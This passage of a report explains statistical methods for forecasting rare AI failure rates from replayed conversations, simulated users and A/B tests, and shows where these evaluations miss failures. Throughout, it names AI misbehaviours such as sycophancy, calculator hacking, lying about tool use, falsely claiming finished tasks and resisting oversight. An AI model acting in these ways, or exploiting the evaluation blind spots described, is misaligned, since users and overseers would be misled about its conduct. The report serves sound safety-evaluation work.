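Developers can also use the rule to choose a sample size. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations and noted that a failure with a true rate of roughly 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size.

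N counts only the answers that a person or an automated grader has judged. A live shadow run might copy 30 million requests, but if the developer grades 2% of the answers, N is 600,000 and the bound is 0.5 failures per 100,000 answers. Grader errors loosen the bound further, and a grader that catches only half of all failures doubles it.

Replay has the same limit. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears in a sample of one million is:

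1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

The developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Williams and colleagues use the same two figures to explain why deployment simulation is unlikely to reveal a catastrophic failure this rare.

### OpenAI's threshold for new kinds of failure

The rule of three assumes that the developer will recognise a failure the first time it happens. That is reasonable for a leaked file, but a kind of failure that nobody has thought of may have to happen several times before anyone notices a pattern.

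Williams and colleagues allowed for this when they registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4. They predicted that ChatGPT's live traffic would contain no new kind of misbehaviour above a certain rate, which they set as follows:

1. They assumed that their search would find any new kind of failure that occurred at least 10 times in the sample.
2. They assumed that there would be at most 10 new kinds.
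3. They accepted a 5% risk of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each kind.
4. They looked for the lowest rate, θ, at which a failure would have no more than a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times.

In symbols, θ is the smallest rate for which

Pr[Binomial(N, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.05 / 10

A failure meets this condition if it would occur about 20 times on average in the sample. The sample contained about 700,000 conversations, so the threshold is one conversation in 35,000, or 0.00286%. At 10 million conversations a day, a failure just below the threshold could occur nearly 290 times.

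The search found no new kind of failure. Whether that means there was none depends on the assumptions, some of which matter much more than others. The table applies the same formula with different inputs.

| Conversations | Occurrences needed | Most new kinds allowed for | Threshold, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 10 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 700,000 | 10 | 100 | 3.4 |
| 700,000 | 100 | 10 | 18.2 |
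| 200,000 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |

Allowing for 100 new kinds of failure instead of 10 hardly changes the threshold, but the threshold is more than six times as high if the search needs 100 occurrences to detect a pattern.

Little evidence supports the assumption that 10 occurrences are enough for the search to find a failure. It has to find 10 answers among 700,000 without a description of what is wrong with them. If it had a 5% chance of detecting each one, it would miss all 10 about 60% of the time. It could also miss a failure however often it occurs, as it would with sycophancy if flattery didn't count as a fault. The one failure the search is known to have found, calculator hacking, was fairly common. OpenAI could test the assumption by picking a category it already tracks, leaving 10 examples of it in a large sample, and checking whether a search without a description of that category finds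 them.

The threshold also applies to live traffic after release, so it isn't a measure of what OpenAI could have found beforehand. The replay behind the GPT-5.4 forecasts used about 200,000 conversations, which gives the threshold of 10 per 100,000 in the last row. Five of the 20 categories OpenAI tracks had lower live rates, including unsafe answers about self-harm (3.7 per 100,000). If those failures had been new with GPT-5.4, the replay could easily have missed them.

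### Why 50,000 sessions may count as far fewer

Both calculations treat sessions as independent, but sessions from the same person are often alike. An engineer who works on one project for a month gives the model similar tasks, with the same files and permissions, so if the first session doesn't provoke a failure, the next 200 probably won't either. Sessions from colleagues on the same project are also similar to each other.

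Suppose the 50,000 sessions came from 200 employees, 250 sessions each. Suppose also that one customer in 200 uses a certain database tool, and the model deletes the wrong records in one of every 50 sessions with that tool. If all customers use the model equally often, the overall rate is 10 per 100,000, well above the bound of 6.

If each of the 50,000 sessions came from a different customer, the chance of seeing no failure would be less than 1%. But the staff trial has only 200 employees, and it may include no one who uses the tool. Even if the employees were a random sample of customers, the trial would have a 37% chance of recording no failures. The developer would then report an incorrect upper bound of 6.

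A developer who knows nothing about how failures cluster can count people instead of sessions. With 200 people and no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 / 200, or 1.5%, on the share of people affected. In the worst case, those people would see a failure in every session, so the bound on the failure rate is also 1.5%, or 1,500 per 100,000. This is 250 times the bound from counting sessions.

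The right figure usually lies between the one from counting sessions and the one from counting people. The trial can't show where, because it contains no failures, so the developer can't measure how they cluster by person. Logs from earlier models may help. If 40 past failures came from 38 people, counting sessions is nearly right, but if they came from three people, counting people is better. Recruiting more people, or people with more varied work, tightens the bound more than asking the same staff for more sessions.

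Sampling several conversations from the same user matters less for Williams and colleagues' 700,000 conversations, because ChatGPT has so many users that a random sample probably contains few conversations from any one of them. It matters more for their replays of internal coding sessions, which all come from OpenAI's employees. Replaying more conversations also can't reveal a failure that the simulated tools never provoke.

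### Replaying more of the risky requests

A developer who can't afford 30 million replays can spend more of a smaller budget on requests that are likely to cause trouble. The resulting failure rate will be too high, but the developer can correct it by giving each group of requests its true weight:

estimated rate = sum over groups of (group's share of real traffic × failures found in the group / requests replayed from it)

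Suppose a filter classes 1% of requests as risky. The developer replays 50,000 of those and 50,000 of the rest, and finds 25 failures among the risky requests and none among the others:

0.01 × 25 / 50,000 + 0.99 × 0 / 50,000 = 0.000005

The estimated failure rate is 0.5 per 100,000 requests. An ordinary random sample of 100,000 requests would contain only about 1,000 risky ones and would have a 61% chance of containing no failures.

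Oversampling risky requests works well for failures that the filter can anticipate, but it makes others harder to find. By the rule of three, finding no failures in the 50,000 ordinary requests still allows a rate of up to about 5.9 per 100,000 of all traffic, compared with 3 for a random sample of 100,000 with no failures. A single failure among the ordinary requests would also have raised the estimate from 0.5 to about 2.5 per 100,000, because each ordinary request in the sample represents 99 times as much real traffic as a risky one. A developer who wants to find new kinds of failure should therefore keep a large random sample as well.

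Williams and colleagues propose this approach as future work. The filter might use topics that caused problems before, or signs that the user was unhappy with the incumbent's answer. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using people's responses to find failures in live conversations. In a replay, signs of unhappiness point to requests that the incumbent handled badly, but the candidate may fail on different ones.

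To make safety evaluation more efficient, OpenAI has since introduced LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), which combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating. A logistic classifier is a simple model that estimates a probability, in this case from an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The name suggests a loop in which a reasoning model judges some conversations, the classifier learns what the bad ones have in common, and its predictions determine which conversations to judge next.

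A loop like this could find many more examples of a rare failure once it has a few to learn from. If no conversation in the early rounds shows the failure, the classifier has no examples of it and may direct the search away from it. To also estimate the failure's rate, the developer must give every conversation some chance of being selected and know what that chance was.

### Making the model itself fail more often

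Choosing risky requests solves only part of the problem, because a model can answer the same request well 9,999 times and badly once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it answered each one 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. A replay that generates one answer per request will miss most of these failures, although they will occur in use if enough people make the same requests.

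Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues first make an unsafe version of the model. They compare its internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add the average difference while it writes, which makes harmful answers more common. They then sample k answers from the unsafe version and correct for its bias:

estimated rate = (1 / k) × sum over answers of [p(answer) / q(answer)] × h(answer)

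Here p is the probability that the original model would write that exact answer, q is the probability that the unsafe version would, and h is 1 if a grader judges the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. This method is called importance sampling. Suppose the unsafe version writes 20 harmful answers in 1,000, and the original model is 200 times less likely to write each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 20 × (1/200) / 1,000, or 10 per 100,000. Sampling 1,000 answers from the original model would most likely have produced no harmful ones.

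In their tests, the method matched the results of 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer, and 500 samples were enough to estimate failure rates around 1 in 10,000. The researchers left out requests for which the 10,000 direct samples contained no failure, so the main comparison doesn't test the very low estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

That request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Another model reworded it in 25 ways without trying to attack Phi-4, and one version had an estimated failure rate of 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher than the original's. Angell and colleagues conclude that the estimate for a single wording is a poor guide to behaviour in deployment. To forecast that behaviour, a developer needs estimates for many requests, worded as users word them and in the proportions users send them. Replay could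 supply those estimates.

The correction is right on average, but an estimate from one set of samples can be far off if the unsafe version fails differently from the original. Suppose the original model's rare failure is to give subtly wrong medical advice, and the unsafe version mostly writes insults. The few samples of bad advice that would carry most of the weight may never appear, and the estimate will then be too low, with no sign that anything is wrong. Long answers probably make this worse, since the ratio p / q is a product over every word or part of a word, and small differences multiply.

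The method requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has but most outsiders don't. It has also been demonstrated only on single answers from models that don't reason before answering. The researchers explain how to extend it to reasoning models and to longer conversations, which would need a simulated user.

*predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes a related shortcut that doesn't need a probability for each answer. The method measures failures in an interpolated model, a blend that fails more often, and extrapolates from there to estimate the failure rate where failures are rare. It can cover a whole test with several turns, as long as the test ends in a pass or a fail. According to the post, the straight-line relationship behind the method is an observed pattern that may break down in other settings.

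### Extrapolating from the worst requests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address the fact that a model receives far more requests after release than in testing. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce a failure, even if none has yet done so, and use the ten most failure-prone requests to predict the highest likelihood of failure for any request in a much larger set.

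If p is a request's failure probability, its score is:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as record floods, suggests that the score of the worst request in n should rise linearly with ln n. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger n.

As a simplified example with two points, suppose the worst request in 100 typically fails once in a million answers (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, so the worst request in 10,000 should fail about once in 460 answers, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who tested 1,000 requests once each would probably have seen no failures.

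Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with generated requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

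Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways to give the same instructions. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full answers and checked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time. Angell and colleagues offer their sampling method as a way to get the probabilities that such forecasts need with less compute.

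Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst request in a new set, and the predictions were close. But the test set and the new set were random parts of one collection with 25 rewordings of each request, so most of the new requests were probably rewordings of ones already tested. That makes the forecast easier, for the same reason that repeated sessions from one employee make a trial look larger than it is.

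Extrapolation assumes that the requests after release come from the same mix as the test requests, only in larger numbers. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens if the mix changes, and they warn that attackers may adapt to the model. They also didn't check forecasts for releases more than 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 test requests to a single day of 10 million conversations means extrapolating by a factor of 10,000. The method also can't predict a failure with a separate cause. If an agent deletes files only when a particular service goes offline, and the service stays online throughout testing, the ten worst test requests contain no information about that failure.

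## What is missed when answers do not reach the people who asked

The requests recorded in shadow logging differ in at least one way from those the candidate will get after release. After the first message of a conversation, the user is replying to the incumbent's answers, so the candidate is never tested on a conversation shaped by its own.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should quit his job to sell candles. The incumbent model responds with a question about his savings, and he gives a figure. If he had instead received the candidate model's answer, which called the plan brilliant, he might have asked for help with a resignation letter. Replay and live shadow runs both miss follow-ups like this because users never see the candidate's answers.

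### How flattery can hide a failure

In an invented example, two chatbot models each encourage a reckless plan in 100 of every 100,000 answers that follow a flattering one, and in 1 of every 100,000 other answers. The incumbent flatters users in 1% of its answers, and the candidate in 20%. The table gives the candidate's results per 100,000 answers.

| | Replay, following the incumbent's answers | Live use, following the candidate's own answers |
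|---|---|---|
| Previous answers that flattered | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Failures after those answers | 1 | 20 |
| Failures after other answers | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| All failures | about 2 | about 21 |

Replay predicts that the candidate will fail as rarely as the incumbent, but in live use it fails ten times as often. In replay, as in live use, 20% of the candidate's new answers are flattering. A developer with a grader for flattery would notice this warning, but would still have to work out what the flattery leads to.

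*The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing* recommends treating a clean live shadow run as a condition for going further, not as grounds for release.

### Why OpenAI found only a modest effect

Williams and colleagues call their method a "single-turn approximation" and acknowledge that it may miss how the user and the model adapt to each other. They report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. This may be because users' reactions mattered little, or because the simulated ones were too unrealistic to help.

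Comparing GPT-5.4's replays on its own conversations with its replays on GPT-5.2's gives better evidence. Users in the first set had been responding to GPT-5.4, so the gap between the two sets includes the effect of their reactions. That gap is a factor of about 2.5 at most, well below the factor of ten in the flattery example.

However, this result depends on how similar the two models are. If the candidate in the example had flattered users in 1.5% of its answers, the live rate would have been about 2.5 per 100,000, and replay would have looked accurate even though flattery made failure 100 times as likely. OpenAI's finding therefore applies to ordinary chat with successive models that behave much alike. An agent's early choices can affect hundreds of later steps, so a small difference between two agents may matter more than it would in chat.

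The effect may have mattered even in the tracked categories. Answers that encourage emotional reliance were three times as common in live use as replay had predicted, and this failure could plausibly build up over a conversation. Williams and colleagues don't attribute the underestimate to users' reactions, and the replay environment may also have contributed.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured how much a model's answer depends on which model wrote the earlier ones. They tested every pairing of nine models, with one model writing all the answers except the last and the other writing the last. They compared the finishing model's score with its score when it wrote every answer itself.

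Switching models partway through a conversation changed the finishing model's success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points on a test where each turn adds instructions. A quarter of the pairings showed a statistically significant effect, five times as many as expected by chance. On a test of questions about a text, switching between GPT-5 models made almost no difference. But on the instruction test, the small GPT-5-nano did 10.6 points better when GPT-5.2 had written the earlier answers. A developer who tests a cheaper replacement on a large model's conversations could therefore overestimate how well it will perform. Both tests used fixed user messages, so these figures don't include the effect of people's reactions.

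### Letting a language model play the user

A developer can supply the missing reactions by having a language model play the user. The candidate answers the last real message, the simulated user replies, and the conversation continues for several turns. Reusing the real user's later messages would not work as well, because a reply such as "yes" or "that one" can become incoherent when the candidate has asked a different question (*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, 2026). Another option is to score only the next answer, but according to *SimulatorArena* (2025), older tests that scored single responses to a fixed, human-written history failed to capture how well a whole conversation went.

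Simulated users need to react as people would, and so far they do this poorly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. These models volunteered more information, stayed polite and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. GPT-4o, for instance, wrote short messages in 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for people.

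In a small experiment, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to act more like the people they had observed. Some of its habits improved, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated customers this agreeable are unlikely to reveal failures that depend on a user losing patience.

Results also vary with the model that plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer comparing two candidates should therefore use the same simulated user for both, and preferably repeat the comparison with a different one.

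Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five attempts with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated attempts. Choosing tasks the agent had failed five times may explain part of the first gap, since an agent that succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. It doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, although the study had only three tasks at each level of difficulty.

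Developers need to tell good simulated users from bad ones, but existing checks miss important faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal, ignoring a requirement or favouring one agent. Three existing sets of checks detected six, five and six of them. Their combined scores even favoured simulated users who had been told to approve broken work. An agent tested with such a user could fail completely and still appear to have satisfied them.

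Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own checks detected all ten faults, but the team designed them with these kinds of fault in mind. When the team applied the checks to six simulators, using 351 real sessions, no simulator came first on all three criteria: ranking agents correctly, behaving like users as a group, and staying faithful to the individual user. The simulator that ranked agents best was not the one that behaved most like real people, so a developer has to decide which quality matters more for the forecast.

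A developer can test a simulated user on the incumbent's logs by comparing its replies with what people actually wrote. This works less well for new behaviour. For example, if the incumbent rarely flattered anyone, its logs contain few examples of how people respond to flattery.

### Reweighting what real users did

Companies that place advertisements have a related problem, because they know how people reacted only to the advertisements they showed. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, describe a solution used with the Bing search engine. Replay, they explain, can predict an outcome only if the developer knows every step between the change and the outcome. When one of those steps is a person deciding whether to click, the developer can't recompute it, but can give recorded decisions more or less weight:

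estimated outcome = (1 / n) × sum over logged cases of [p_new(choice) / p_old(choice)] × outcome

Here n is the number of logged cases, and p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the old and new systems would make the choice the old one made. The calculation is a form of importance sampling applied to people's reactions.

Suppose the old system shows advertisement A to 80% of visitors and B to 20%, at random, and the new system would reverse these shares. Among 1,000 visitors, the 800 who saw A clicked 40 times, and the 200 who saw B clicked 20 times. Each click on A gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and each click on B a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4:

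(40 × 0.25 + 20 × 4) / 1,000 = 9%

The old system's click rate was 6%, so the new one should do better. The estimate uses real reactions without showing anyone the new system's choices. It is valid only if the old system chose partly at random and gave every advertisement the new system might show some chance of appearing. If the old system never showed B, the developer has no reactions to B to reweight.

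Chatbots seem to meet these conditions, since they usually choose their words partly at random and a developer can calculate the probability of an answer. The difficulty is length, because the ratios for the individual tokens (words or parts of words) multiply. Suppose the candidate is only slightly less likely than the incumbent to choose each token of a 200-token answer, with a ratio of 0.9 every time. The weight of the whole answer is:

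0.9^200 ≈ 0.0000000007

The weight is about 7 in 10 billion, so a million answers with this weight would together count for less than a thousandth of one answer. Nearly all the weight would belong to answers that the candidate would often give but the incumbent almost never gave, so the logs would contain few or none of them. The problem is worse for a whole conversation, because the ratios multiply across its answers.

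Bottou and colleagues discard cases with extreme weights and calculate how far off the estimate could be as a result. This is useful if the discarded cases represent a small part of what the new system would do. With long answers, they would represent almost all of it, so the calculation would place the failure rate somewhere between 0 and 100%.

A developer can avoid the tiny numbers by weighting the kind of answer instead of its exact wording. In the flattery example, the developer would replay the candidate and give each case that follows a flattering answer a weight of 20 (20% / 1%), and every other case a weight of about 0.81 (80% / 99%). The estimated failure rate per 100,000 answers is then:

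1 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.81 ≈ 20.8

This matches the live rate, but only because the developer suspected flattery and because people in the example react to both models' flattery in the same way. The estimate would also be noisy, because in a replay of 200,000 requests, about 2,000 would follow a flattering answer and only about two of those would lead to a failure. Replaying more of the conversations in which the incumbent flattered someone would reduce the noise.

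### How use changes after release

Some requests are missing from the old logs because nobody had a reason to make them. If the candidate is the first model that can send email, past conversations won't show how people use that ability or what goes wrong when they do. Williams and colleagues point out that even oversampling risky conversations won't reveal a new danger if none of the old requests provoke it.

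A change in who uses a model can shift its failure rate even if the model and tasks stay the same. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). If AAVE speakers grew from 10% to 40% of users, the overall success rate would fall from about 49% to 46%. A developer who expects such a shift can reweight the results for each group. However, the simulated customers matched AAVE speakers less closely, so simulation would not be a reliable substitute for data from those users.

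Attackers deliberately change their requests in response to the answers they get. The old logs contain their attempts against the incumbent, and many of them will have kept using whatever worked on it. After release, they can look for weaknesses specific to the candidate and share any prompt that succeeds. A failure that was absent from a million replayed conversations could then become common within days, which no calculation based on the earlier rate would have predicted.

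Ordinary users adapt too. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator. Some used DALL-E 2 and others used its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, but nobody knew which they had. People with DALL-E 3 produced closer matches. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, in effect a replay, they got only 51% of that improvement. The other 49% came from people adjusting their prompts to the better model.

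Participants made this adjustment in a session of at most 25 minutes, so users don't need months with a model to adapt to it. The experiment used images instead of chat, and a bonus encouraged people to keep improving their prompts. The experiment measured quality, but adaptation could also increase failures. People who find that a model handles hard tasks well may give it riskier ones, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview.

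### Releasing to a small share of the public

A developer can measure how people react to the candidate by letting some of them use it. In an A/B test, the developer should pick those users at random and keep each person on one model throughout, so that their later messages respond to that model's answers. If the candidate in the flattery example gave 100,000 answers on its first day, the developer would expect about 21 failures, compared with 2 from the same number of incumbent answers. The developer would find the problem that replay had missed within a day, but users would see about 19 extra failures.

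Random assignment matters because the two groups might otherwise differ in ways that affect the result. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for kidney stones. One succeeded in 83% of patients and the other in 78%, yet the second did better on both small and large stones. Its overall rate was lower because doctors had used it more often on the harder cases. A candidate could likewise look safer than the incumbent if the developer first offered it to people with easy requests.

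A/B tests can also show whether to trust offline scores. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends running the same automatic judge on the answers or recommendations that users saw during the test, and checking whether the version it scored higher also did better with those users. If that version won in only 11 of 20 tests, a developer would have little reason to rely on the judge's scores in the next one. A large gap between the scores and the test results can also help the team find the problem, since the judge may be giving higher scores to a style that users don't care about.

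Developers usually run A/B tests only on versions that did well offline, so this check can show that the judge scored a bad version too high but seldom that it scored a good one too low. Spotify mentions a possible example of a missed improvement, in which the coding evaluations of a company called Qodo showed no gain from Claude Opus 4.5 although the model had become much better at long tasks. Occasionally testing a version with a slightly lower quality score would help reveal such cases, provided it had passed the safety checks.

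Spotify's experiments show why a good offline score isn't enough. Teams there roll back about 42% of the experiments they launch because something else got worse, such as crash rates or the number of people who keep using the service. Offline evaluations had not detected these problems. The figure shows how often a test with real users finds something that developers had not measured beforehand. It isn't an error rate for offline scores, because it covers changes across a music service and includes measures that the evaluations were never meant to predict.

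The outcome measured in an A/B test can mislead, as user ratings did before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, people thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that an automatic check of the shop's or airline's records marked as failures. Some of these disagreements arise because the check is faulty and accepts only one final state of the records. But a customer who is told that a refund has gone through usually can't see whether it has, and may give a high rating to an agent that did nothing.

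Users who leave can distort satisfaction figures too. Suppose 1,000 people get the incumbent, all of them keep using it, and 850 are satisfied. Another 1,000 get the candidate, 200 give up on it, and 720 of the remaining 800 are satisfied. Among remaining users, the candidate leads by 90% to 85%, but among everyone assigned to each model, it trails by 72% to 85%. To avoid this distortion, the developer has to count everyone in the original groups.

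Some harms take longer to appear than most tests last. Bottou and colleagues describe how too many irrelevant advertisements can teach people to ignore advertisements or lead them to switch search engines, and say that a reliable experiment typically takes a couple of months. A chatbot that encourages emotional reliance might likewise get good ratings for weeks. A small test may also attract few attackers, who have more reason to study a model once everyone can use it. To detect slow effects, a developer can release the candidate widely but keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the incumbent for several months. This means running two models for longer, and the comparison becomes less useful if the developer changes either model during that time.

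## Who can see the logs and check the forecasts

Even after release, a developer can measure a model's failure rate only in the conversations it has the right and the technical means to read. OpenAI's ChatGPT forecasts leave out temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and all conversations from staff, Enterprise customers and people who haven't agreed to share their data. Williams and colleagues also excluded traffic from Codex and the API (which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products).

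Some failures are probably more common in the excluded traffic, so the forecast may be too low for them. People may choose a temporary chat for subjects they don't want recorded, such as self-harm, sex or a crime, and people who refuse to share their data may have similar reasons. A companion app that uses the API can give the model instructions that make emotional reliance more likely than in ChatGPT. Agents that delete the wrong files will mostly do so in Codex, which OpenAI studied separately, but only in its own employees' sessions. Excluding ChatGPT Enterprise could make the forecast too high for sexual content, since people using it at work probably ask for less of it than other users do.

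The check after release can't reveal the problem, because it leaves out the same conversations as the forecast. Suppose a model fails in 10 of every 100,000 answers that researchers can read and in 100 of every 100,000 that they can't, and the answers they can't read make up 20% of the total. The overall failure rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 per 100,000. A replay forecast of 10 would match the rate that researchers measure after release, although the true rate is nearly three times as high.

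OpenAI left out attachments for technical reasons, so its engineers could presumably add them. The privacy exclusions are harder to remove, but a large business customer could run the same grader on its own conversations and send OpenAI only the counts. Williams and colleagues warn that privacy changes can alter which conversations are available. If many people with mental health problems stopped sharing their data, the measured rate of harmful mental health answers would fall even if the model behaved as before.

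### What outsiders can verify

OpenAI holds the conversations, runs the graders and publishes the comparison, so outsiders have to take most of the result on trust. The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts in a public archive, so outsiders can compare the March forecasts with their April replacements and check the arithmetic in the published tables. But OpenAI releases only totals, so outsiders can't draw their own sample, read the flagged answers or recount the failures.

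The team miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, an error that favoured replay, and had to find the mistake itself because no outsider had a separate count. When OpenAI decided that it had changed its method too much to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly, nobody else could check them.

### A public substitute for private conversations

Outsiders can run their own replay if they have a suitable collection of conversations. To test how well this works, Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private conversations with WildChat, a public collection. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to publish the transcripts without identifying details. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final answer for about 100,000 of these conversations, and the researchers compared the resulting failure rates with the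 live ones.

The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. If a failure occurs 30 times per 100,000 answers, a forecast off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 12 or 73. The WildChat forecasts were also correct about which of two models would perform better 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but still wrong in more than a third of cases.

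Sheahan and Carroll ran a similar test on five models, adding o3 and GPT-5, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking about as often on the old conversations as in live use, even though the conversations were well over a year older than the model. New failures can therefore show up on familiar kinds of request.

Forecasts based on WildChat were much less accurate in six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. A gap that large can't be typical of forecasts in the six categories, because they supplied almost a third of all forecasts, and only 5% of all forecasts missed by more than a factor of 11. A few very large misses probably raised the average.

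WildChat's poor result here is still unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting. The live rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where people use agents less than in Codex, so WildChat would probably be an even worse guide to a coding agent's behaviour.

Outside researchers would face further obstacles that this test avoided. OpenAI ran the replays with the same safeguards as its live product, whereas outsiders usually reach a model through the API, where the instructions and safeguards may differ. Outsiders also can't test a candidate before release unless the developer gives them access. And WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models, because its requests come from people using older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to run the same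 comparison on their own traffic.

Outsiders generally can't read a model's full reasoning either. In Sheahan and Carroll's test, the average error in the categories that depend on this reasoning rose from 3.6 to 4.0 when graders couldn't see it. Williams and colleagues report lower figures, 2.5 and 3.1, but these cover only three of the five models.

Without the reasoning, the average error changed only modestly, but the error for answers that conceal uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense, because a confident answer reads the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

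### Agreement with an artificial audit

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag misaligned answers without giving it a list of failures to look for. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to provoke deception, resistance to oversight and other serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

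This is surprising, since one method uses ordinary requests from years ago and the other uses invented, high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Models that behave well in everyday conversations may also behave well when the stakes are high, in which case WildChat results provide some evidence about serious risks. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as invented facts and excessive compliance, in which case both methods mostly measure general quality. Anthropic could help to settle this by ranking the models on Petri's most serious failures alone and checking whether the ranking still agrees with the one from WildChat.

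The agreement is also less well supported than it looks. Some points on the published Petri chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to infer which models they represented. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge reversed only five of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias. Even a correct ranking doesn't measure how often a model will fail.

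### What outside reviewers have seen

WildChat can't replace records of limited internal use, because those records cover unreleased models working on a company's own systems. Most of what the public knows about failures during internal use comes from the developers. For example, OpenAI chose what to publish about its long-running model and gave no failure rates. However, outsiders have completed several reviews using internal material.

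In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot study of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluators had access to the companies' most capable internal models and non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions it identifies.

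Access to logs is of limited use if outside reviewers don't have time to read them. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits investigating the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

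Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much reviewers' access can vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but couldn't compare it with the underlying records. Anthropic could veto their review, but the review appeared without redactions.

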